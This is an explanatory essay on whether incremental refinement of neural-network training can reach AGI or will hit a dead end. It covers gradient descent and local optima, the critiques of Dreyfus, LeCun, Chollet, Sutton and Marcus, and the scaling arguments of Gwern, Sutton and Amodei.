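# Whether incremental improvement of one technique can reach qualitatively different capabilities

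## The question, and how a search can get stuck

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether many small improvements to one technique can add up to abilities of a different kind, or whether those abilities require a different technique. The technique in question is usually the training of neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. This kind of training produces the large language models behind today's chatbots and software agents. Some researchers expect a steady supply of refinements to this technique to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly everything human minds can do. Others expect refinement to stop short of AGI, at a point where further progress requires a new method. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), for example, argues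 that current methods will keep progressing but that none of the known ways of advancing them is enough for AGI.

This doubt is much older than language models. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field, Minsky (1961) doubted that any one simple mechanism would yield an efficient and general problem-solving machine. His example was hill-climbing, a search by small improving steps, of which gradient training is one form. But he also thought that plain hill-climbing on one level may sometimes look like a sudden jump of insight on a lower level.

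Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about the answer because they develop and test their methods on current systems, and a replacement might lack the properties those methods rely on. They also care because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, if an ability can appear after a small increase in model size or training time, tests of earlier versions offer little assurance about the final version.

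### Gradient descent

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network does on its task. This number is the loss. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network from Scratch*, use a simple version: take the difference between the network's output and the correct output, square it, and average over the training examples. The examples stay fixed, so the loss depends only on the parameters, and it makes sense to look for the small change in the parameters that would lower it fastest. Gradient descent finds that change from the slope of the loss. For a single parameter w the update rule is

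new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss at old w)

where η (eta), the learning rate, is a small positive number that controls the length of the step.

A very small network might only multiply its input by w. If its one training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6, the loss is (2w − 6)² and the slope is 8w − 24. At w = 1, the network outputs 2 instead of 6, so the loss is 16. The slope is −16, so the loss falls as w grows. With η = 0.05, the rule gives w = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps get shorter as the slope flattens, and w approaches 3, where the loss is zero. With η = 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8 and nearly double the loss, to 31.36.

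Large networks have billions of parameters, so the slope becomes a list with one entry per parameter, called the gradient, and all the parameters move at once. Calculating the gradient from all the data at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

### Two peaks

The loss in this example is a single valley, so taking small enough steps downhill leads to the bottom. By contrast, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the losses of deep networks, which have many layers of units, as full of separate low points, flat stretches and saddle points (places where the slope is zero but some direction still leads to improvement). Classical theory would expect SGD to get trapped on such a loss.

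If we turn the picture upside down, so that better candidates stand higher, a search landscape is the set of all candidates a search could visit, with each one's score as its height. Barto's *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space* builds a search from a set of candidates, a function f that scores them, and a rule that lists the neighbours N(x) of each candidate x. The neighbours are the candidates that a single simple change to x can reach. The search stops at x when no neighbour scores higher, that is, when f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in N(x). If some candidate further away scores higher, x is only a local optimum and the search is trapped there.

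Here is a landscape with ten candidates in a row.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A climber starts at position 1, moves one position at a time and takes only upward steps. She stops at position 3, at height 6, because both neighbouring positions are lower. She cannot reach the higher peak at position 9 because the path there first drops to height 1. She could reach it if she started elsewhere, such as at position 7, where the path climbs all the way to the top, or if she were willing to lose height for a while. More time or a more accurate altimeter would not help her.

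A longer stride would also free her from position 3, with no change to the terrain. If she could move up to five positions at once, she could step from 3 to 8, at height 7, and from there to 9. Whether a position is a local optimum therefore depends on which positions count as its neighbours as well as on the heights, so anyone who claims that a technique has reached a local optimum needs to say which changes to the technique count as small.

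For really difficult problems, Minsky thought finding any significant peak at all was a bigger obstacle than false peaks. He wrote that the landscape of such problems consists mostly of flat regions ("mesas"), where a small change usually makes either no difference or an enormous one. Barto gives the example of searching through random lists of cooking instructions, scored by taste. Almost none of them produces anything edible, so the climber has no slope to follow. One of Barto's remedies is to use prior knowledge of the problem to define a different space of candidates with fewer flat regions, but the designer of the search has to do this because the climber cannot.

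### Training search and design search

Progress in AI involves two searches, and it matters which one an argument is about. In the training search, gradient descent adjusts the parameters of one fixed design. In the design search, researchers explore different objectives, methods and architectures (the fixed layouts within which training sets the parameters).

Suppose a model can only multiply its input by w, as before, but now has three training examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and correct outputs 1, 0 and 1. The loss, measured as average squared error, is (2w² + 2)/3. Its curve is again a single valley, and gradient descent will find the bottom from any starting point. At the bottom, w = 0, the loss is still 2/3, because no straight line through the origin fits those points. Further training therefore won't solve the task, even though gradient descent does not get stuck.

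Now a designer adds a second parameter, v, which multiplies the square of the input, and starts it at zero. Nothing about the model's outputs changes at that moment. But the loss has become (2w² + 2(v − 1)²)/3, the old resting place now lies on a slope, and ordinary gradient descent along v takes the loss to zero. What looked like the end of the road was the end for one design, and a fairly modest change of design was enough to get past it. (Whether real dead ends are like this one, or need something far more drastic, is a good part of what people disagree about.)

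The inference can also fail in the opposite direction, from the limits of design search to the limits of training. A designer deciding whether to swap one kind of layer for another usually has no slope to follow, so she has to build the new version, train it and compare. Barto describes bacteria with a similar handicap, which climb towards food but learn how good a spot is only by swimming there. This is a reason to think that researchers who make small changes to the best current design could miss a better one far away. But it doesn't mean that training can make only small changes to what a network does. A continuous path of other settings, each with its own loss, connects any two settings of the parameters, and many tiny moves can end far from where they began.

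The two searches also differ in who carries them out. Barto calls hill-climbing greedy, because it takes the best step available regardless of what that step rules out later, and irrevocable, because it never returns to a candidate it has left. Plain gradient descent comes close to this. A research community may or may not, since its members can revive an idea that everyone dropped twenty years ago, or spend years on a method that scores worse than the current best. Whether enough of them do so depends on people, money and institutions, not on the shape of a loss landscape.

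### How wide is "one technique"?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) answers the common objection that AGI needs a new paradigm by saying that the key question is "how much of a new paradigm do we need?" The question is useful to both sides because some people in this dispute use "the current technique" much more broadly than others.

Some people use "one technique" to mean today's language-model recipe, which is to pretrain a transformer (the network architecture behind language models since 2017) to predict text, then train it further on human feedback and on long written-out reasoning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the founder of AMI Labs, meant this recipe when he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from systems that can understand and predict the physical world, not from language models. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*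 (2026), a Chinese report of the talk, LeCun granted that text prediction does very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. His counterexample was driving, which any teenager learns in a few hours of practice but no AI system yet does under all conditions.

Others mean any deep network trained by gradients, whatever its data or architecture. Alexander reads LeCun as allowing that the first AGI may come from this larger family. On Alexander's reading, Gary Marcus, another well-known sceptic, expects AGI to require ideas from deep learning combined with something else.

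One can also mean neural networks of any kind, with any rule for adjusting them. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely be a neural network in this sense, because he considers the human brain to be one.

Whether a technique should be refined or replaced can depend on how broadly it is defined. As Alexander describes LeCun's position, the language-model recipe should be replaced, but gradient-trained deep networks might only need refinement. These views are consistent, and someone who defends deep learning in general may not disagree with him. If the technique is defined as neural networks of any kind, it is hard to insist on replacing it, because the brain is evidence that some neural network has human abilities. But agreeing on this settles little, because the definition includes learning rules that nobody has thought of yet, and the existence of a network with human abilities does not show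 that a series of small improvements to current networks would lead to it.

Under a narrow definition of the technique, ordinary refinements start to count as replacements. Alexander's list of landmarks on the road to modern language models includes the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and in 2024 chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If the technique is text prediction alone, the field has already moved beyond it, but if it is the transformer plus whatever people add to it, the field spent those years improving one technique. A paradigm shift replaces the main method with one that is not a modification of it, so a forecast that AGI will or won't need one is hard to assess until the forecaster says what counts as a modification.

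### Two senses of "qualitatively different"

The phrase "qualitatively different" is just as hard to define. It can mean that a system does something earlier versions could not. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes a 2022 definition from Wei and colleagues, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

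It can also mean a new kind of internal mechanism. We cannot tell from the addition scores whether the largest model had learned to carry digits or had stored many more sums, and for some purposes that difference matters. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where good performance comes with new, compressed representations inside the network. They compare language models to calculators, which have long beaten people at arithmetic using separate engineered routines, but cannot draw analogies between those routines or adapt them to something new.

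A model can suddenly show a new behaviour long after the mechanism behind it began to form. The clearest case that Barez and colleagues discuss is grokking, which researchers have studied most closely in small networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Such a network soon gets its training examples right by memorising them, but for a long time afterwards it does little better than chance on sums it has not seen. Then its accuracy on new sums rises sharply. When researchers looked inside, they found that the circuit for the general rule had been growing gradually throughout this delay, although the test scores did not reveal it. The jump came once this circuit took over and the memorising parts dropped away.

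The scoring method can also cause a jump in scores. If a test gives no credit for a nearly right answer, the score may jump while the probability the model assigns to the right answer rises smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore distinguishes jumps created by the metric from sharp transitions that depend on the system's size and from the formation of a new mechanism.

A sceptic may claim that refinement only ever gives better versions of the same thing. The evidence that could change the sceptic's mind depends on whether the claim is about behaviour or mechanism. A test that earlier models failed and a later one passes is direct evidence against the claim about behaviour. A sceptic whose claim is about mechanism can accept every such result and still deny that anything new is happening inside the network, so testing that claim requires examining the network's internals.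 Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

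## The case that refining one method leads to a dead end

The oldest version of the case, which doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks, dates from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that optimism about AI rested on a "first step fallacy". People saw a program do something simple and assumed it was the first in a series of steps that would end in success. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since 1965, returned to the point in 2012. He observed that someone climbing a hill keeps getting higher but has no assurance of ever reaching the sky.

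The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The evidence that a method will reach human-level intelligence is the progress it has made so far.
2. A method that will eventually stop short can also make progress for a long time.
3. So progress so far does not guarantee that the method will reach human-level intelligence.

This seems right. The climber in the previous section gained height with every step from position 1 to position 3 and still ended up at a local optimum. But this modest conclusion leaves open whether anything blocks the path. Dreyfus went well beyond it when he added that we have no reason to think we are making progress towards AI at all.

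Early success can be evidence that a method will reach its goal, even though it doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a method must pass ten stages, and we think it equally likely that the path is clear or that an obstacle blocks one stage, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. If the method passes five stages, the odds that the path is clear rise from 1:1 to 2:1, because a method with a blocked path would get that far only half the time. After nine stages the odds are 10:1. But if we believe that any obstacle must be at the last stage, nine successes leave the odds at 1:1. The first-step argument is therefore strong when the early tasks are easy in some way that the final one is not, but weak when the difficulties are spread along the route, and a critic who wants to show that a method will fail has to name the obstacle.

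### Papert's reply

Dreyfus made this case in a 1965 paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that in each, striking success on simple problems was followed by mounting difficulty. He blamed the assumption that human intelligence works by following explicit rules. He argued that people sense what matters in a situation without spelling it out, and that no formal system captures this. Stager and Martinez recount the dispute in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*

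Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, answered Dreyfus in 1968, accusing him of the "Unthinkable Fallacy", which is declaring a procedure impossible merely because one cannot think how to carry it out. Papert distinguished Turing Barriers, which are limits on what any finite machine can do, from Theory Barriers, which are limits set by the present state of knowledge. With a Theory Barrier, he wrote, "the limitation is in us, not the machine." He thought Dreyfus kept mistaking Theory Barriers for Turing Barriers.

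Stager and Martinez point out that computers went on to do the things Dreyfus had ruled out, including chess, useful translation and face recognition. This is strong evidence against the claim that no machine could do them, but weaker evidence against the claim that the methods of 1965 could not. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used explicit rules and examined 200 million positions a second, according to Sublime (2024) in *The AI Race*. So refining the old approach worked for chess. Face recognition, however, became routine only after researchers found better ways to represent images and trained systems on large amounts of data. Anyone who argued in 1965 that hand-written rules would not be enough for face recognition would have had a good case.

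A Theory Barrier can thus be a real dead end for one method even if another method could reach the goal. Papert's reply doesn't apply to critics who claim only this, as most of today's best-known critics do. These critics differ on which method is the dead end and what they think it lacks.

### LeCun and language models

Yann LeCun's criticism has the narrowest target, large language models. He said in Paris in July 2026 that they are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He had left Meta in November 2025 to build an alternative, and reportedly raised $1 billion for it.

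LeCun's main reason is that a system that acts must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. His alternative is a "world model". In an October talk in Seoul, reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), he described it as a model that takes the state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. The system can then plan by trying out sequences of actions before it commits to any. His company builds these models with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that learns to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every detail. This is still deep learning, the larger family of methods that LeCun would keep.

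As evidence, LeCun notes in a report by Jo (2026), *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old manages without training. The imbalance is real, but it isn't clear that his explanation fits all of it. He says the need to predict consequences applies to action in "the real world or the digital world", yet he also counts coding among the strengths of language models. A model that writes, runs and repairs a program is acting in the digital world, so either it predicts the consequences well enough or it doesn't need to. LeCun could answer that software gives quick and exact feedback and a kitchen does not, but then the obstacle is narrower than his principle suggests.

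LeCun also makes a large exception for mathematics and software development. In the Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he says that outside these two fields, current AI replays humanity's accumulated knowledge. He explains the exception by saying that sequences in those fields are predictable, which does not fit well with a proof nobody has written before. He has still kept his conclusion, and he restated it in November 2026 with a calculation.

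### A toddler's data

According to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report of the interview, a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each. This is nearly all the publicly available text on the internet, and a person would need thousands of years to read it.

20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to about 115 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100.

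16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

By age four, a child has taken in at least as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models process in pretraining. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, and it corrects the impression that a model trained on the whole internet must have taken in far more data than any person. But two roughly equal totals cannot show that one of them is too small. If the amount of data determined ability, a language model and a four-year-old would have similar abilities, and they don't. The argument depends on a further premise, that sight supplies something text leaves out, which LeCun takes to be a grasp of physics, cause and effect, and space.

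Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information. A toddler who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns next to nothing. A long physics textbook contains perhaps 2 megabytes of plain text, as much as one second of sight, and summarizes centuries of observation. If only a tenth of the visual data were useful, the child's total would drop to about 12 terabytes, well below the total for text. Nobody knows what fraction is useful, so the near-equality of the two totals means little.

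This objection doesn't show that text is enough. Repetition helps make what we see easy to learn from, because we learn how objects persist and move by seeing them change only slightly from one moment to the next. Writers tend to leave such things out because every reader knows them. But people blind from birth receive almost none of the 115 terabytes and still develop ordinary human intelligence, so intelligence cannot require that data. They do have touch, hearing and their own movements, none of which a text-only model has.

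If LeCun is right that text lacks something essential, the natural remedy is to add the missing data, and gradient training works on video as well as on words. In Jo's report, LeCun himself describes today's language models as capturing knowledge from text, images and video. The calculation is therefore an argument against training on text alone, and leading models are no longer trained that way. His claim that models trained on more than text still lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect needs separate support.

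### Chollet and frozen curves

François Chollet attributes the obstacle to the training method, not the data. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a deep network as a very large curve that training fits to a dataset and then freezes. The frozen curve is a kind of database. It can retrieve what it has stored and blend neighbouring items, which Chollet calls interpolation, so it does well on anything close to its training data. But an unfamiliar situation may need a procedure that isn't stored and has to be put together on the spot. Chollet thinks a frozen curve can't do this, and that making it bigger only lets it store more.

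He gives the example of ChatGPT, which for some months after its release would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the web is full of the trick question in which both weigh one kilo. He also points out that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people worked out the physics and needed very few. These examples fit his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into the ability to handle new situations. By this definition, skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, since engineers can produce it with more data.

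In 2019 Chollet published ARC-AGI, a test of adaptation. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Between 2019 and 2025 basic language models grew about 50,000-fold, and their scores on the test rose from 0% to around 10%. Chollet expects his readers to score above 95%.

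That is impressive evidence against scaling alone, but the theory behind it is less secure. Fixed parameters do not imply fixed behaviour. A computer processor's circuits never change, yet it can run programs written after it was made, because it has a memory to write in. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back has a similar kind of memory. Chollet also argues that a network trained on sums does not learn the exact addition algorithm, because smooth transformations are poorly suited to step-by-step rules. But the small networks in the grokking experiments did form a circuit for the general rule of modular addition. That task was tiny, so the result shows that gradient training can find an exact rule, but not that it usually does.

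Chollet has since revised part of his view. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that uses a lot of computation to reason about each problem before it answers. It scored 76% on ARC-AGI at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet wrote that for the first time an AI model "showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. He credits test-time adaptation, in which a system either searches through possible lines of reasoning or adjusts its parameters using the puzzle's own examples. He still holds that fitting a curve to data and then freezing it was a dead end, and he regards the change in 2024 as a paradigm shift.

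Others may call it a refinement, because adjusting parameters on a puzzle's examples is gradient descent done later than usual, and a written chain of reasoning is still text that a language model predicts. On that broad definition, the technique in Chollet's own history got past an obstacle he had thought inherent in it. He expected the next obstacle to need something beyond the adaptation methods of 2024, since o3 did badly on the second version of his test. That forecast looks less likely to be right now that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version.

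Chollet's proposed remedy is also fairly conciliatory. He wants to add program synthesis, an automatic search for short programs that fit the given examples, with neural networks guiding the search towards promising candidates. He calls it a complement to deep learning, not a replacement. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured his harsher remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, but he made that remark in 2024, before o3. It is also a complaint about the design search, specifically how much of the field's effort went into language models, so it could be fair even if those models had no ceiling.

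### Sutton and imitation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Predicting the next word gives a model no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens there can show that it chose badly. It also stops learning once training ends, whereas an animal learns all its life. Sutton therefore considers language models the wrong base even for a system that later learns from experience. His criticism applies to imitation and one-off training, not to neural networks or gradient descent.

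Game-playing programs give some evidence on whether imitation is a bad start. By Sublime's account, AlphaGo learned the board game Go from 160,000 human games before it improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and surpassed it after 40 days of self-play, as Sutton would predict. But when the same company turned to StarCraft II, a video game with vastly more possible moves, learning from scratch was not feasible. AlphaStar learned from 65,000 human games before starting self-play, and it too found strategies that surprised the best players. Imitation was a handicap, or at least unnecessary, when trial and error alone could succeed, and it helped when trial and error alone could not. Most of what people want a general AI to do is more like StarCraft than Go in this respect.

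### Marcus and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks deep learning will fall short unless it has symbolic components, which apply exact rules to explicit symbols, as a calculator does. His most recent test case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved in November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but wrote that it did not mean AGI had arrived and doubted that the approach would work as well in other fields.

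Marcus likens the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not carry over to much else, and he gives two reasons. First, Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Second, the work relied on Lean, a symbolic system that checks each step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable.

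Marcus makes a good point about checking. A model can try many ideas and learn from failure much faster when a program can check each attempt with certainty, and few fields offer that. The proof seems to be weaker support for his view about symbols. Lean can check a proof, but here a neural network working with a mathematician came up with the steps. If Marcus counts a network that uses an outside symbolic tool as a hybrid, then the missing ingredient was already available, and adding it took no new paradigm. If he thinks the symbols have to be part of the model's own design, Lean's contribution doesn't support his case.

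In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a small experiment that bears more directly on the hybrid idea. Their system, AlexNot, has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the hybrid scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, better than either system alone. So the symbolic part solved puzzles that the neural part missed, and did it with very little computation. But two systems with different weaknesses often do better together, whatever they are made of, and much larger models that the contest's hardware limits exclude have scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2. The result suggests that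 symbolic methods are useful and efficient, but it isn't enough to support Marcus's claim.

### Against deep learning as a whole

Some critics reject all deep neural networks as a route to AGI. Sublime argues that they are poor candidates, whether they play games, generate images or hold conversations, because their shared technology has inherent limits. One of his better examples is AlphaStar, which at first could play only one of StarCraft's three sides, and only on maps it already knew. Even a weak human player can handle an unfamiliar map. But AlphaStar dates from 2019 and plays only one game, so its failures are good evidence about systems of that type but weaker evidence about a general model trained on thousands of kinds of task. Sublime's paper also appeared in January 2024, before the reasoning models that changed Chollet's mind.

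*For the Record* (2023), an anonymous forum post, makes the most sweeping claim. Its weak thesis is that current deep learning paradigms will not be enough to create a superintelligence. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning as a component, and even a few network layers for processing images would refute it. The post defines deep learning as any architecture with millions of randomly initialised parameters, arranged in largely uniform layers and updated by a simple algorithm such as backpropagation (the standard way to compute the gradient). To count as a superintelligence, a system must be powerful enough to end all debate about whether it is one, for instance by enclosing a star to harvest its energy.

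These definitions make the prediction clear, but the author offers no argument for it and says so at the start. The strong thesis is hard to believe. Even if deep learning could never reason, it is very good at recognising images, so a builder would need some grounds for leaving it out. One commenter put the probability of the strong thesis below 15%.

Other commenters objected to the choice of target. An AI that could automate research would matter enormously long before anyone enclosed a star, and the post makes no prediction about whether deep learning can produce such an AI. One commenter thought the key question was whether an AI built by machine learning could build a superintelligent successor. That successor might contain no deep learning, in which case the strong thesis would be true even though deep learning had led to it.

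## The case that refining one method can get there

People who think deep learning can reach general intelligence defend two different claims. The strong claim is that the method already works and mainly needs more computation, data and parameters. The weak claim is that gradient-trained networks will stay at the core of the system but need further parts, such as lasting memory, reinforcement learning, and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends). Chollet's complaint about frozen curves is a serious problem for the strong claim, but under the weak claim it is closer to a known gap that further parts could fill.

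### Why predicting text might demand general abilities

The pseudonymous writer Gwern set out the strong version of this case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was 117 times larger. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which OpenAI had not trained it to do. Gwern concluded that once researchers have a design that scales, training ever larger networks on varied data will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all of the data at once.

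What a language model has left to learn changes as training goes on. A program that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7. The errors that remain between 2 bits and 0.7 include predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can lower its loss further only by getting such cases right, and that seems to take some grasp of cause and effect.

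The network memorises sums at first. Gwern reckons that a network can probably store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so memorising takes less space early on. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and at some point the general procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them. The networks in the grokking experiments went through a similar shift from memorising to generalising on a tiny scale.

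Gwern had long found this argument unconvincing as a forecast. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training would ever reach that loss. The necessary text might not exist, the network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or abstraction might need another architecture. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it kept improving at the predicted rate.

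### What a scaling law predicts

That rate comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings, Gwern gives it as

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations a second). The loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A formula of this shape, with one quantity raised to a fixed power, is a power law.

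Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times more computation, it gives 1.24. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 18% to about 29%.

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 10%, so halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much computation. But computation has been growing exponentially. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to 10. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes three years. The formula has to fail eventually, since it would take the loss to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly.

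It is also unclear what the scaling law reflects. *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), a tentative blog post, argues that it mostly reflects the structure of the data, provided the architecture is general enough. If so, replacing the transformer might change little, which supports keeping the current method. But the curve would then describe only how quickly a network learns what is in its data, not whether it would gain abilities that the data do not require.

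Even a perfectly smooth fall in loss doesn't show which abilities will appear, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in ten thousand depends on some skill, and acquiring it raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. The loss drops by about 0.0002. The fall from 1.73 to 1.24 could come from more than two thousand such skills, or from none if the model only gets better at names and dates. (Whether abilities emerge suddenly is a separate dispute.) Gwern asks in an essay what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do, and answers "I don't know."

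In a later essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern points out a problem for the 2020 argument. Even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, but it does far worse than people on benchmarks and real tasks. So predicting better than people on average cannot be enough for human-level understanding. Gwern suggests that people predict better on the tokens that matter. The average gives those tokens no extra weight, so training doesn't prioritize getting them right.

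### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, whose criticism of language models appeared in the previous section, also wrote the historical argument that their defenders like to cite. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off and a more general method that used far more computation overtook those programs.

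Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so a method that can turn more of it into better results keeps improving, while a piece of human knowledge helps only once. He names two methods that scale this way, search and learning. He adds that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, so programmers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover them. In his account, a simple objective leads to general abilities because the complexity comes from the world, and the learner only has to be able to capture it.

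This is good evidence against hand-built knowledge, but weaker evidence that the present method won't be replaced. In speech recognition, statistical models called hidden Markov models beat the hand-built systems, and deep learning later beat the hidden Markov models. Someone who had spent forty years refining hidden Markov models on ever faster computers would have followed Sutton's lesson and still been overtaken. Sutton can therefore believe the lesson and reject language models without contradicting himself. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. He calls it "totally curable" with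 the ideas behind continual backprop, which modifies the standard training algorithm. A defender of the weak version would readily count that as a refinement.

Genewein and colleagues qualify the idea that if search is at the heart of intelligence, more computation should mean more intelligence. They point out that giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every domain that isn't a toy, including chess. A chess position offers around 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every line of play needs about 35 times more computation to look one move further ahead (counting each player's move separately). A thousandfold increase lets it look less than two moves further. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, can at best cut the multiplier to about 6, and the same increase then adds almost four moves. On this view, the big gains come from searching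 more efficiently, with better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of which positions are promising.

This counts against reading Sutton as claiming that computation is all anyone needs, because somebody has to find the more efficient search, and scaling laws don't predict when they will. It falls short of refuting him, since learned estimates are themselves a product of learning at scale.

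Raw quantity may achieve more once a system has reached human level. Genewein and colleagues think it hard to deny that millions or billions of such systems, each running far faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence. Their argument concerns what could follow AGI and doesn't show how to reach it.

### Amodei's big blob of compute

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a view close to Sutton's lesson but applies it to the systems Sutton rejects. He first wrote it up in 2017 as the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and repeated it in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He says that clever new methods matter very little and that only about seven things do matter: the amount of computation, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep driving improvement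 at any scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic stable.

Amodei attributes the emergence of general abilities mainly to the breadth of the training data. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction, and getting better at fiction did little for its performance on other text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, performing a crude linear regression without having been taught to. He thinks reinforcement learning is repeating this history as it moves from contest mathematics to code to many other tasks, and that scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time the training time is multiplied by a given factor.

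AI companies pay for practice environments in which models learn to use particular programs, such as Slack. Patel asked Amodei why anyone would need to build these if models could learn on the job as people do. Amodei answered that the aim is breadth, and that no one is trying to cover every skill. This disagreement is testable. If practice on a hundred office programs makes a model competent at a new one, Amodei is right about what the environments are for. If each new program needs its own environment, Patel's suspicion that something is missing becomes much more plausible.

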